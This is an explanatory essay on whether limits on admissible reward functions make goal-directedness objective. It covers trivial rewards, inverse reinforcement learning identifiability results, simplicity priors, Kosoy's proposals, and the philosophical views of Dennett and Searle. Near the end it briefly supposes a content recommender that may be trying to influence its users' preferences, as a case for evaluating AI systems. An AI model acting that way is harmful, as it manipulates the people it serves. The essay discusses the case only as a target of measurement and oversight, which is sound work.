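# Whether limits on admissible rewards make goal-directedness an objective property

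## Why goal attribution needs a limit on which rewards count

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's pursuit of some goal explains its behavior. People attribute goals to animals, to one another and to machines. This is useful because a goal carries over to new circumstances in a way that a record of movements does not. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the standard laboratory test. A rat has learned to run to water at one place in a maze, and the experimenter moves the water. Psychologists take it as evidence of a goal if the rat stops running to the old place after little further training, and they attribute the running to habit if it keeps going there.

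In formal work, a goal is usually a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and a system has the goal to the extent that it acts to collect high numbers. This definition is precise but permissive, because any behaviour maximises some reward function. Saying that a system has a goal therefore rules nothing out until someone limits which rewards count. The remaining dispute is whether a goal found under such a limit is a fact about the system or about the vocabulary an observer chose to describe it.

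### A mouse in a corridor

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example in which a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor. A block of cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and gets the cheese if it moves to that end.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation, the action a system takes or the probability of each action. With two situations and two moves, the mouse has four policies that involve no chance: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, and always go right. A mouse that flips a coin each time also has a policy, which gives each move a probability of one half.

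Suppose the cheese reward is 1 if the mouse ends up with the cheese and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the two positions of the cheese, the cheese-seeking mouse gets 1, the cheese-avoiding mouse gets 0, and the others (including the coin-flipper) get one half. A policy is optimal if no other available policy has a higher expected reward, so the cheese-seeking policy is optimal here. The particular numbers matter little. MacDermott and colleagues use +1 and −1 instead, and the same policy is optimal. Abel and Ho explain that this is a general feature of utility functions, which are decision theory's counterpart of rewards. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fix a utility function only up to a change of scale and starting point. This freedom is harmless because every version expresses the same goal.

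The choice of variables determines which rewards an observer can write down. An ontology, here, is the set of variables that an observer, a designer or the system itself uses to describe the world. The cheese reward belongs to an ontology with a single variable, whether the mouse obtains the cheese. Another observer might record only which end of the corridor the mouse reaches. In that ontology, the observer can't write the cheese reward but can write a reward of 1 for reaching the left end. The table gives the expected reward of each policy under both rewards, and under a third that the next paragraphs explain.

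| Policy | Cheese reward | Left-end reward | Trivial reward built from that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Away from the cheese | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always left | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always right | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The first observer thinks the always-left mouse is aimless because it does no better than a coin-flipper. The second thinks it pursues the left end perfectly and that the cheese-seeker is the aimless one.

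### The trivial reward

Suppose the ontology now contains both the position of the cheese, $s$, and the mouse's move, $d$. Take any of the four policies, call it $\pi$, and define

$$R_\pi(s,d) = 1 \text{ if } d = \pi(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the trivial reward for $\pi$, which gives the mouse reward for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes. A mouse that follows $\pi$ gets 1 every time, which is the maximum. Each of the other three policies differs from $\pi$ in at least one of the two situations, so it gets at most one half. The policy $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal one of the four. The same construction works for the mouse that runs away from its food.

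A trivial reward can be constructed even for a stone. If a stone sits in the middle of the corridor and staying put counts as a third option, the stone's policy is to stay put wherever the cheese is. Its trivial reward gives 1 for staying put, and by that standard the stone is a perfect maximiser and every mouse that moves is a failure. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, uses a creature twitching on the ground as a similar example. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and so has the "goal" of doing so, and a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

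The coin-flipping mouse needs a slightly different argument, because no reward for single moves can make flipping strictly better than both of the moves it chooses between. The expected reward of flipping is only an average of the expected rewards of those moves. But a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including flipping. Abel and colleagues note that work on inferring rewards from behaviour has had to deal with this result since the late 1990s.

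This point applies only to single policies. In the corridor, no reward for moves and cheese positions can rank both always-left and always-right above both of the remaining policies, because the expected rewards of the first pair always add up to the same total as those of the second. Abel and Ho report a general theorem that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest state. So rewards cannot express everything a person might want of a system. The difficulty about goals remains, because it requires only one suitable reward for each behaviour.

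The trivial reward adds nothing to the behaviour it was constructed from, since the reward and the policy can each be derived from the other. If someone lengthens the corridor or moves the cheese to the other end halfway through, the trivial reward implies nothing about what the mouse will do next, whereas the cheese reward implies that a competent mouse will turn round when the cheese moves. Any useful account of goals therefore needs an admissible class, the set of reward functions it allows to count as goals. Goal-directedness is then the degree to which pursuing some reward in that class explains a system's behaviour.

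It is easy to find a class of rewards that leaves out the trivial one. MacDermott and colleagues observe that any measure of goal-directedness must exclude it, and they mention two ways to do so: leave the system's own actions out of the variables, or penalise complicated rewards. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, then the only possible rewards, ignoring differences of scale, are preferring cheese, preferring its absence, and indifference. The always-left mouse is then optimal only for indifference, so it no longer counts as having a goal. But this result depends heavily on which variables remain. If they are the position of the cheese and the final position of the mouse, the move itself is left out, but it can be inferred from the final position. The trivial reward can then be restated as a reward for ending up on the left.

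A stone can also behave optimally without any contrived reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) imagines a "Cheese-Craving Stone" that cannot move. Because it has no alternatives, nothing it could have done would have earned more of the plain cheese reward. MacDermott and colleagues exclude this case by giving a score of zero to any system that cannot affect the reward, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may be enough. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that whether the mouse counts as a black-hole collector depends on the ontology. This is a weak objection to the score, because if all moves bring the same reward, no policy does better than any other and the score is again zero. The objection is stronger if the ontology uses finer variables. Separating falling in from the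 left and falling in from the right allows rewards that distinguish the moves, so a mouse that always falls in from the left now counts as having a goal, although its behaviour is the same.

### Grounds for choosing a class

Three justifications for a limit are on offer.

A reward passes the test of predictive usefulness if assuming that the system pursues it helps predict what the system does. This is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. MacDermott and colleagues based a measure on this idea, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how much better than chance a given reward predicts a policy.

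Another justification appeals to natural abstractions, the concepts that the environment leads different observers to form, whatever vocabulary they start with. On this view, a reward counts if it concerns features of the world that these concepts describe. A leading candidate for such a feature is a natural latent, a hidden variable that makes several observed parts of the world independent of one another once its value is known, and that an observer can recover from any one of those parts.

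The last limit is based on the designer's ontology. A reward counts if it uses the variables in which whoever built or trained the system described its task. For the mouse, these would be whatever the experimenter decided to record.

### Three verdicts on a limit

Whether any of these makes goals objective depends on what "objective" means. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) distinguishes between intrinsic and observer-relative features. An object may have a certain mass and be partly wood and partly metal, and these features are intrinsic because it has them whatever anybody thinks of it. Observer-relative features are true of a thing only in relation to someone who describes or uses it. The same object is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one, or regard it as one. Searle's rough test is whether the feature could exist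 if there had never been any sentient beings. Makers and designers count as observers for this purpose, which matters for the third justification.

Searle adds that observer-relative features are not matters of opinion. Anyone can check that the object is a screwdriver, and a person who calls it a teaspoon is wrong. "Objective" therefore has two senses. A judgement is objective if its truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes or feelings about the matter, and a thing or feature is objective if it exists independently of minds. Being a screwdriver is objective only in the first sense.

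The mouse's left turn is clearly intrinsic, but it is harder to say whether its pursuit of the cheese is. Searle holds that mental states are intrinsic to the creatures that have them and that many animals are conscious, so on his view a live mouse's craving for cheese would presumably be intrinsic too. This view helps little when we have only a policy and a list of candidate rewards, or when we don't know whether the system has a mind.

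The problem has a close precedent in the theory of computation. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argued that, on the textbook definition, anything that someone can describe in zeros and ones is a computer. He said the wall behind him was therefore running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. The interpretation is made to fit whatever the wall does, just as the trivial reward is made to fit whatever a system does. Searle granted that a tighter definition, such as one requiring the right causal relations among program states, would probably exclude the wall, but he denied that it would make computation intrinsic. He wrote that people might discover an object in nature that is shaped like a chair, but that it would function as a chair only relative to someone who used it or regarded it as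 one.

One could reject that last step, because if the tighter definition mentions only causal relations, it is hard to see what the observer contributes. The precedent is still useful because it distinguishes ruling out the stone from making the mouse's goal objective, which are easy to confuse. A limit on rewards may rule out the stone and still leave the mouse's goal dependent on whoever set the limit.

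A property can be relative to a frame without being observer-relative in Searle's sense. A passenger sitting in a train has a velocity of zero relative to the carriage and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, whether or not anyone is watching. Goals may be similar. Whether the always-left policy is optimal for some reward in a given class is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone having thought of that class. An observer would matter, if at all, only in choosing which class counts.

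Abel and colleagues argue that measuring a system's agency requires first fixing a "reference frame", a term they borrow from physics. Theirs includes the boundary between the system and its surroundings, a set of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Here, a "frame" means the choices we must make before attributing a goal, such as the system's boundary, the variables and the class of admissible rewards. There are then three possible verdicts on a proposed limit on rewards.

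It could be *arbitrary*. Rival limits give other answers, and nothing speaks for this one over them except that somebody picked it.

Goal-directedness could be *relative but determinate*, as velocity is. Once the frame is fixed, whether a system is goal-directed has a definite answer that investigators can get right or wrong, though the answer may differ in another frame.

Or the result could be *invariant*, meaning that it is the same in every frame that meets a stated, non-arbitrary condition. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, a body's acceleration is the same in every inertial frame, that is, every frame in which a body free of forces keeps a constant velocity. A person must be able to state and defend the condition without knowing the answer in advance. If the condition were "all frames in which the mouse wants cheese", the frames would agree perfectly, but this would prove nothing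 because the condition assumes the answer.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, and their examples do show that judgments about agency change with the frame. But this dependence is compatible with both the first verdict and the second. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive power as one candidate. It would take a further argument to show that all frames are equally good, and another to show that no reasonable condition picks out a group of frames that agree.

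A limit can also be principled without being objective in the stronger sense. Searle argues that, given that people value survival, there are excellent reasons to say that the heart's function is to pump blood, and biologists discovered that this is its function. If people thought that the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. The causal facts are the same in both cases. Many philosophers of biology reject the conclusion that functions depend on values. Larry Wright, whom Searle cites, proposed that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there, which would make functions a matter of causal history. Searle replied that colds would then have the function of spreading cold germs. Whoever is right about hearts, good reasons for a limit on rewards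 do not settle whether the limit is objective, because reasons often derive from a purpose and purposes differ between observers. An experimenter who studies feeding has good reason to record whether a mouse reaches the cheese, while one who studies left-right bias has equally good reason to record which end it reaches.

One of these two experimenters reports that the always-left mouse has no goal, and the other reports that it pursues a goal without a single lapse, though both have done the arithmetic correctly. If the limits they used are arbitrary, they have nothing further to find out. If goals are relative but determinate, both reports are true once each states its frame, just as both velocities of the train passenger are, and the experimenters can only disagree about which frame suits the purpose. If goals are invariant, either one of the two frames fails the condition or someone has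 made a mistake. Rajcic and Søgaard argue against invariance. They hold that several equally valid readings of a system's intentions can coexist as long as each predicts successfully in its own context, and that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals a relation between the system and the modelling framework.

MacDermott and colleagues want measures of this kind to be used for governance and for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Their example is a content recommender suspected of trying to influence its users' preferences. Suppose the company that runs it finds no such goal, but an outside evaluator using different variables does. If goals are only relative to a frame, both findings could be correct, and a regulator would have to decide which variables matter before asking what the recommender is trying to do.

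## What proofs show about inferring goals from behaviour alone

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works out reward functions from behaviour, have proved that behaviour reveals almost nothing about a system's goals without further assumptions. This holds even if an observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The proofs that a goal can be recovered all assume something about the system's beliefs, its competence, or the states of the world on which its reward may depend.

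### Rewards that fit any policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Their basic setting has a finite list of states, a state being a description of the situation at one moment, and a reward $R$ that gives each state a number. The observer knows how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other, and assumes that the system acts optimally. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Let the matrix $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities when the system takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ those when it follows the policy $\pi$. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem as follows: $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ if and only if,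 for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the total discounted reward the system can expect from each state by following $\pi$. The inequality requires that no single departure from $\pi$ in any state raises that total. The zero reward always satisfies it, because every policy is optimal for that reward, and many other rewards usually do too.

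Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This yields a single answer, but the behaviour gives no reason to think that the system has that reward rather than another that fits.

The zero reward doesn't explain a policy, because every policy is optimal under it. We could rule it out by requiring the policy to do strictly better than every alternative. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes a utility function that meets this requirement. It extends the trivial reward from the corridor to systems with memory. An action earns 1 if the policy would take it after the entire history of observations and actions so far, and 0 otherwise. Such a function exists even for a robot that constantly twitches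 or an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A".

Shah was responding to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI system will leave no inconsistencies in its choices for others to exploit, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will pursue goals. The last step doesn't follow, because the twitching robot maximises expected utility without pursuing a goal. Shah traces the problem to what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete histories, maximising expected utility rules out no policy. If they are snapshots of the world at one time, it may rule out some. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility depends only on snapshots, and adds that such utilities can't capture everything we're interested in.

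McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a stronger theorem about which policies a goal can single out in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They leave both the system's goal and its beliefs open, and combine the two in a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that also produces a success signal. The imagined environment represents what the system believes and need not resemble its real surroundings. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an action to chance.

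The proof is in a companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. As with the coin-flipping mouse, a policy that randomises can't be the only optimum, because its probability of success is an average of those of the policies it mixes.

To prove the converse, we can take any deterministic policy $\pi$ and build an environment that supplies random inputs and gives the success signal with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as the system follows $\pi$. Once the system departs from $\pi$, it never succeeds again. A system that follows $\pi$ goes $n$ steps without success with probability $(1/4)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing from $\pi$ before its first success, so it succeeds with probability below 1. The observer has in effect attributed to the system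 the belief that success becomes impossible if it ever departs from $\pi$.

On this definition, a system has a goal exactly when it never acts at random, so a clock has a goal just as a chess program does. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents by their behaviour, and say their framework still lacks a way to tell useful attributions from useless ones.

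One might hope to exclude contrived attributions by requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in. This doesn't help either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible run of inputs and actions, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of it. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, except that the system must also suppose that it has not yet succeeded. (If it has, nothing it does matters any more.)

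These results assume finite sets of inputs and actions, discrete time, and an observer who knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs. They also assume unlimited memory, and this assumption matters more. For example, suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off fails, and so does always driving on. Turning off with probability one half at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and this random policy is the only optimal one without memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that their equivalence can fail when memory is limited. They suspect that such limits may help to explain why some attributions are better than others, but they have not proved this.

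### Staying and switching

Shah's contrast between histories and snapshots suggests a simple limit: admit only rewards that depend on the state of the world. This limit achieves little by itself, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two places, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". If the state is just the place, there are four deterministic policies. For each one, the table gives a reward that makes that policy uniquely optimal.

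| Policy | If the state is the place | If the state also includes the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain there | 1 for being at A | 1 for being at A |
| Go to B and remain there | 1 for being at B | 1 for being at B |
| Always stay | None | 1 if the last action was "stay" |
| Always switch | None | 1 if the last action was "switch" |

The middle column follows because one action always leads to A and the other to B, so the system chooses between A and B at every step. If one place has a higher reward, the only optimal policy is to always choose the action that leads there. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal. Always staying leads to A from one place and to B from the other, so it can be optimal only when the rewards are equal. The same is true of always switching.

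Once the state includes the last action, a reward can favour staying or switching, and each of the four policies is uniquely optimal for some reward. The system moves exactly as before, and the reward still depends only on the state.

The larger state also makes new policies possible, since the system can now respond to its last action. For example, it might alternate between staying and switching. No reward on the enlarged state makes alternating uniquely optimal, because the last action has no effect on where the system can go next. But if the state includes the last two actions, a reward of 1 whenever they differ makes it uniquely optimal. Each addition to the state allows more policies, and a state that contains the whole history gives Shah's construction again. Limiting rewards to states therefore restricts nothing unless the limit also specifies what a state contains.

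### Whether simplicity helps

An obvious reply is that a reward for having just switched is contrived, and that an observer should prefer the simplest goal that fits. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) examines this idea for humans, who often fail to get what they want. The paper represents a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows the environment and the person's whole deterministic policy, but not how rational the person is.

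If simplicity plays no role, every reward $R$ fits every policy $\pi$, because the observer can pair $R$ with a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. So whatever policy a helper follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward the person might have under which the helper's loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that a preference for short descriptions does not rule out degenerate pairs of planner and reward. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. One degenerate pair combines the zero reward with a planner that always produces $\pi$, and another combines the trivial reward for $\pi$ with a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A short program can recover $\pi$ from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward, and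 another short program can turn $\pi$ into either degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits $\pi$.

By the same reasoning, if $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does a pair with the reward $-R$ and a planner that responds to any reward as $p$ would respond to its negative. The two descriptions have about the same length. The cheese-seeking mouse might be a competent mouse that wants cheese or a perfectly incompetent mouse that wants to avoid it.

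Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that the pair a sensible person would choose takes considerably longer to describe than the degenerate ones. A full account of human irrationality would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. The argument is plausible for human beings but has little force for the mouse, whose competence and taste for cheese are both quick to describe. The tie between the cheese-lover and its incompetent opposite remains, though we can break it by assuming that mice are roughly competent. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions "normative". They hold that people must share some of them, since people often agree about one another's preferences, but that observing behaviour cannot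 supply them.

There is a further difficulty about the measure of simplicity itself, because the length of a program depends on the language. Write $K_L(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ in the language $L$. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose programming languages $L$ and $M$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_L(x) - K_M(x)| \le c.$$

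The proof is that a program written in $L$ will run on a machine that uses $M$ if an interpreter for $L$ is put in front of it, and the length of the interpreter does not depend on $x$. The theorem guarantees agreement only about large differences, though it is often a good reason not to worry about the choice of language. Suppose the cheese reward is $k$ bits shorter than the left-end reward in $L$. In $M$, the cheese reward may be up to $c$ bits longer than in $L$ and the left-end reward up to $c$ bits shorter, so their order is certain to stay the same only if $k$ is greater than $2c$.

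In the corridor, every comparison falls below that threshold. Two bits can identify any of the four deterministic policies along with its trivial reward, whereas an interpreter may take hundreds or thousands of bits. A language with a built-in symbol for cheese makes the first mouse's goal the simplest, and one with a built-in symbol for "left" favours the mouse that always turns left. The two experimenters' dispute therefore recurs as a dispute over which programming language to use.

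The constant can be arbitrarily large. Mindermann and Armstrong mention a language in which "0" encodes the sensible pair and everything else is enormously long. They exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which operations like reversing a reward take little code, and they note that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. Their own result about simplicity therefore also depends on a choice of language, though a much milder one than building in a symbol for the answer.

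### Kosoy's restrictions

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, has proposed two ways to exclude contrived goals without listing the acceptable ones. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* treats two situations as the same "instrumental state" if, whatever the system did from then on, it would have the same probabilities of making the same observations in both. An instrumental reward function assigns rewards to these states, and a probabilistic mixture of states gets the probability-weighted average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that a reward function is instrumental exactly when there is an experiment that the system could begin now, and would be certain to finish, whose result gives an unbiased estimate of the present reward.

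The system need not observe its reward while it acts. Kosoy imagines a machine that pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter reveals the contents but ruins them. The reward can still depend on the number of paperclips in the box, because the machine could open the shutter and count them.

In the stay-or-switch example, this definition removes the last action from the state. Being at A after staying and being at A after switching lead to the same observations whatever the system does next, so they are one instrumental state and have one reward. No reward then makes always staying or always switching uniquely optimal, as was the case when the state was only the place. This restriction is better than simply stipulating that the last action be left out, because it gives a general reason for doing so. Kosoy describes rewards defined on instrumental states as "automatically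 defined in all ontologies".

That description holds only after someone has fixed the system's possible actions and observations. If a counter on the wall records each switch and the system can read it, past switches have observable consequences again, and a reward may depend on them. This seems right for a system that can read a counter, but it makes the result depend on where the observer draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings.

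Limits on rewards leave another gap if an observer may attribute any beliefs to the robot. The observer can suppose that the twitching robot believes a lamp will go out permanently if the robot ever stops twitching. A reward for the lamp being lit counts as an instrumental reward, and given this belief, it makes twitching the only optimal behaviour.

Kosoy's other proposal closes this gap by charging for complicated beliefs as well as complicated goals. Let $C$ be a measure of complexity that counts the length of a program and also the time and memory it needs. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a set of beliefs $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well, judged by $U$ and $\zeta$, satisfies

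$$C(\pi') \ge C(U) + D(\zeta) + g,$$

where $D(\zeta)$ is a charge that grows as the beliefs depart from a standard starting point. The score is high only if doing well at the goal is much harder than stating it. Chess is a good example, because the rules and the aim fit into a short program, while playing well at reasonable speed takes either a long program or a great deal of computation. The trivial reward earns no credit, since it is about as complex as the policy it was made from. The cheese-seeking mouse earns little either, because heading for the cheese is as easy to describe as wanting it.

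The invariance theorem limits this proposal too, but less severely. Changing the language changes the score by at most a constant, so a very high score remains high in any language that is not too exotic. An infinite score would be the same in every language, but no system with finite memory can have one, because a program of finite length could copy its behaviour and do equally well. For real systems, then, Kosoy's score is determinate only once a language is fixed, and the choice of language matters less the more demanding the behaviour is. It is unsettled whether a high score also implies that the system has essentially one goal. Kosoy conjectured something of this kind but later judged the formal statement probably false, while leaving open that a variant might hold.

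### Choosing the environment

An experimenter can learn more about a mouse's goal by changing the maze. Amin and Singh proved how much an experimenter can learn this way when they control which action leads where. No experiment can determine the reward's scale and starting point, though this ambiguity is harmless. Nor can any experiment rule out the zero reward, since a system that is indifferent to everything might happen to behave like one that isn't. For every other reward on a fixed list of states, Amin and Singh give a procedure that recovers the reward to any desired precision, up to scale and starting point.

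The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by comparing states in pairs. In each state of a pair, one action keeps the system where it is and the other moves it to the paired state. If the system stays in the first state, that state is at least as rewarding as the second. One environment can hold many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.

The experimenter then offers a gamble in each remaining state. One action keeps the system there for good. The other sends it permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ or to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range of possible $\alpha$ to find the value at which the system is indifferent between the two actions. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the current state is worth $1-\alpha$ at that value. For $d$ states and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$,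 the number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. About 27 environments are enough for 1,000 states and an error of 0.01.

Control over the environment makes a large difference even in less ideal conditions. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried more than a thousand times to infer these values from a single maze, using various settings of the standard method. Even the best setting had an average worst-case error of more than 5.

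This is the most encouraging of the theorems. It shows that much of the ambiguity Ng and Russell found comes from watching a system in only one environment, but it relies on three strong assumptions.

To infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone, we must assume that it acts optimally in every environment, including ones it has never encountered. More experiments can't fully test this assumption, because an incompetent mouse that hates cheese would behave in every maze exactly like a competent mouse that loves it.

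The reward must also stay the same from one environment to the next.

Finally, Amin and Singh's theorem requires that someone supply the list of states and that the experimenter can choose freely which states each action leads to. The second requirement can't be met if the state includes the last action, because no arrangement of walls can make a switch lead to a state in which the last action was "stay". The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the rewards that caused the trouble in the stay-or-switch example. It shows that the values of the listed states can be discovered, but doesn't determine which states should be on the list.

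### Predicting behaviour somewhere new

Amin and Singh recover a system's goal by assuming that the system understands its environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, that the goal is known but the beliefs are not, and ask what the system will do in an environment where nobody has observed it.

In the proofs, an AI system has a world model, a set of equations that determine each variable from others and from hidden background factors. The system makes the decision that its model predicts will give the highest utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer sees those effects and the resulting utility, but not the model.

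The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, whose outcomes also depend on blood pressure. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, treatment 1 helps everyone and treatment 0 helps half. Suppose doctors give every patient a drug that fixes blood pressure at that level. The data don't determine which treatment would then help more patients, because they don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed. In one model that fits all the data, treatment 1 helps 80% of patients and treatment 0 helps 20%. In another that fits equally well, treatment 0 helps 80% and treatment 1 helps 40%. An observer who knows the system's exact goal therefore still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

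Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. Let $z$ be the value that the new environment imposes, let $P_d(z)$ be its frequency in the old environment under decision $d$, and let $E_d[Y \mid z]$ be the average utility in those cases. When the system has no further information about the individual case, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some alternative $d$ satisfies

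$$P_d(z)\,E_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,E_{d^*}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the utility of $d$ if all the unobserved cases turn out as badly as possible, and the right side is the utility of $d^*$ if they turn out as well as possible. For treatment 1 against treatment 0, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the inequality fails by 0.4. With the treatments reversed, it fails by 0.8. The system may therefore believe that treatment 1 is anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0. The data have narrowed this range from the original −1 to 1, but not enough to settle the choice.

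The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Observing a grounded system in several environments also gives tighter bounds. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns that some part of the environment has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the system did before. They prove a similar limit for some beliefs about hypothetical cases. For example, behaviour in the original environment can never show that a system believes its decision would have been worth less for the same person in a different social group.

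These bounds require the observer to see the utility that the system maximises, and with an unfamiliar system the observer usually can't. In a variant of the medical example, the system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded measure in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded result is good. The bounds then widen only modestly, and the system may believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 0.64 worse than treatment 0 to 0.82 better. If the observer assumes nothing about how the system's notion of health relates to the recorded measure, the bounds return to the full range of −1 to 1.

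## Philosophical arguments for counting goals by how well they predict

The proofs show that many goals fit everything a system does, but most of these goals are useless for predicting what it will do next. Under the intentional stance, the test for a goal is whether attributing it to the system helps to predict behaviour.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we base the prediction on its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

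Dennett gives rules for what a system ought to believe and want. We assume that it believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience, and that it wants ordinary things such as food, comfort and survival. Stranger beliefs or desires need a special explanation. For example, a man may falsely believe there is a snake on the barstool because he truly believes that he seems to see one. These rules restrict beliefs as well as goals, which the proofs suggest is necessary. McGregor and colleagues could find a goal for any clock by supposing it believes that success becomes impossible if it ever departs from its routine. Dennett would ask how the clock came to believe this, and nothing in a clock's history could explain it.

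On Dennett's view, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. This makes having goals a matter of degree, since the strategy works for people, most other mammals and chess programs, but only to a small extent for clams and thermostats. An electrician even applied it to lightning, telling Dennett that lightning wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

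### Excluding the trivial reward

Anyone can apply the intentional stance to anything. In Dennett's example, we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because the attribution gives us no predictive power "that we did not antecedently have". We already knew it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

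The trivial reward fails for the same reason, since nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system does. The zero reward fails because it favours no prediction over any other. The cheese reward passes because a few runs in the corridor are enough to suggest it, and we can apply it to mazes that nobody has built yet.

The test of prediction can't rule out the hypothesis that the mouse hates cheese but is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it. Dennett excludes this hypothesis by adding a rule of method, which is to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward only as circumstances demand. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the test of prediction.

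### The Martian physicists

The lectern doesn't count as an agent because *we* gain nothing from treating it as one, so the result may depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point by imagining Martians who are so good at physics that they can forecast the stock market by tracking particles. They never need to treat anyone as having beliefs. If having a goal just means that attributing one helps a predictor, people seem to have goals from one another's point of view but not from the Martians'.

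Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in the world. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. They could still fail to see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

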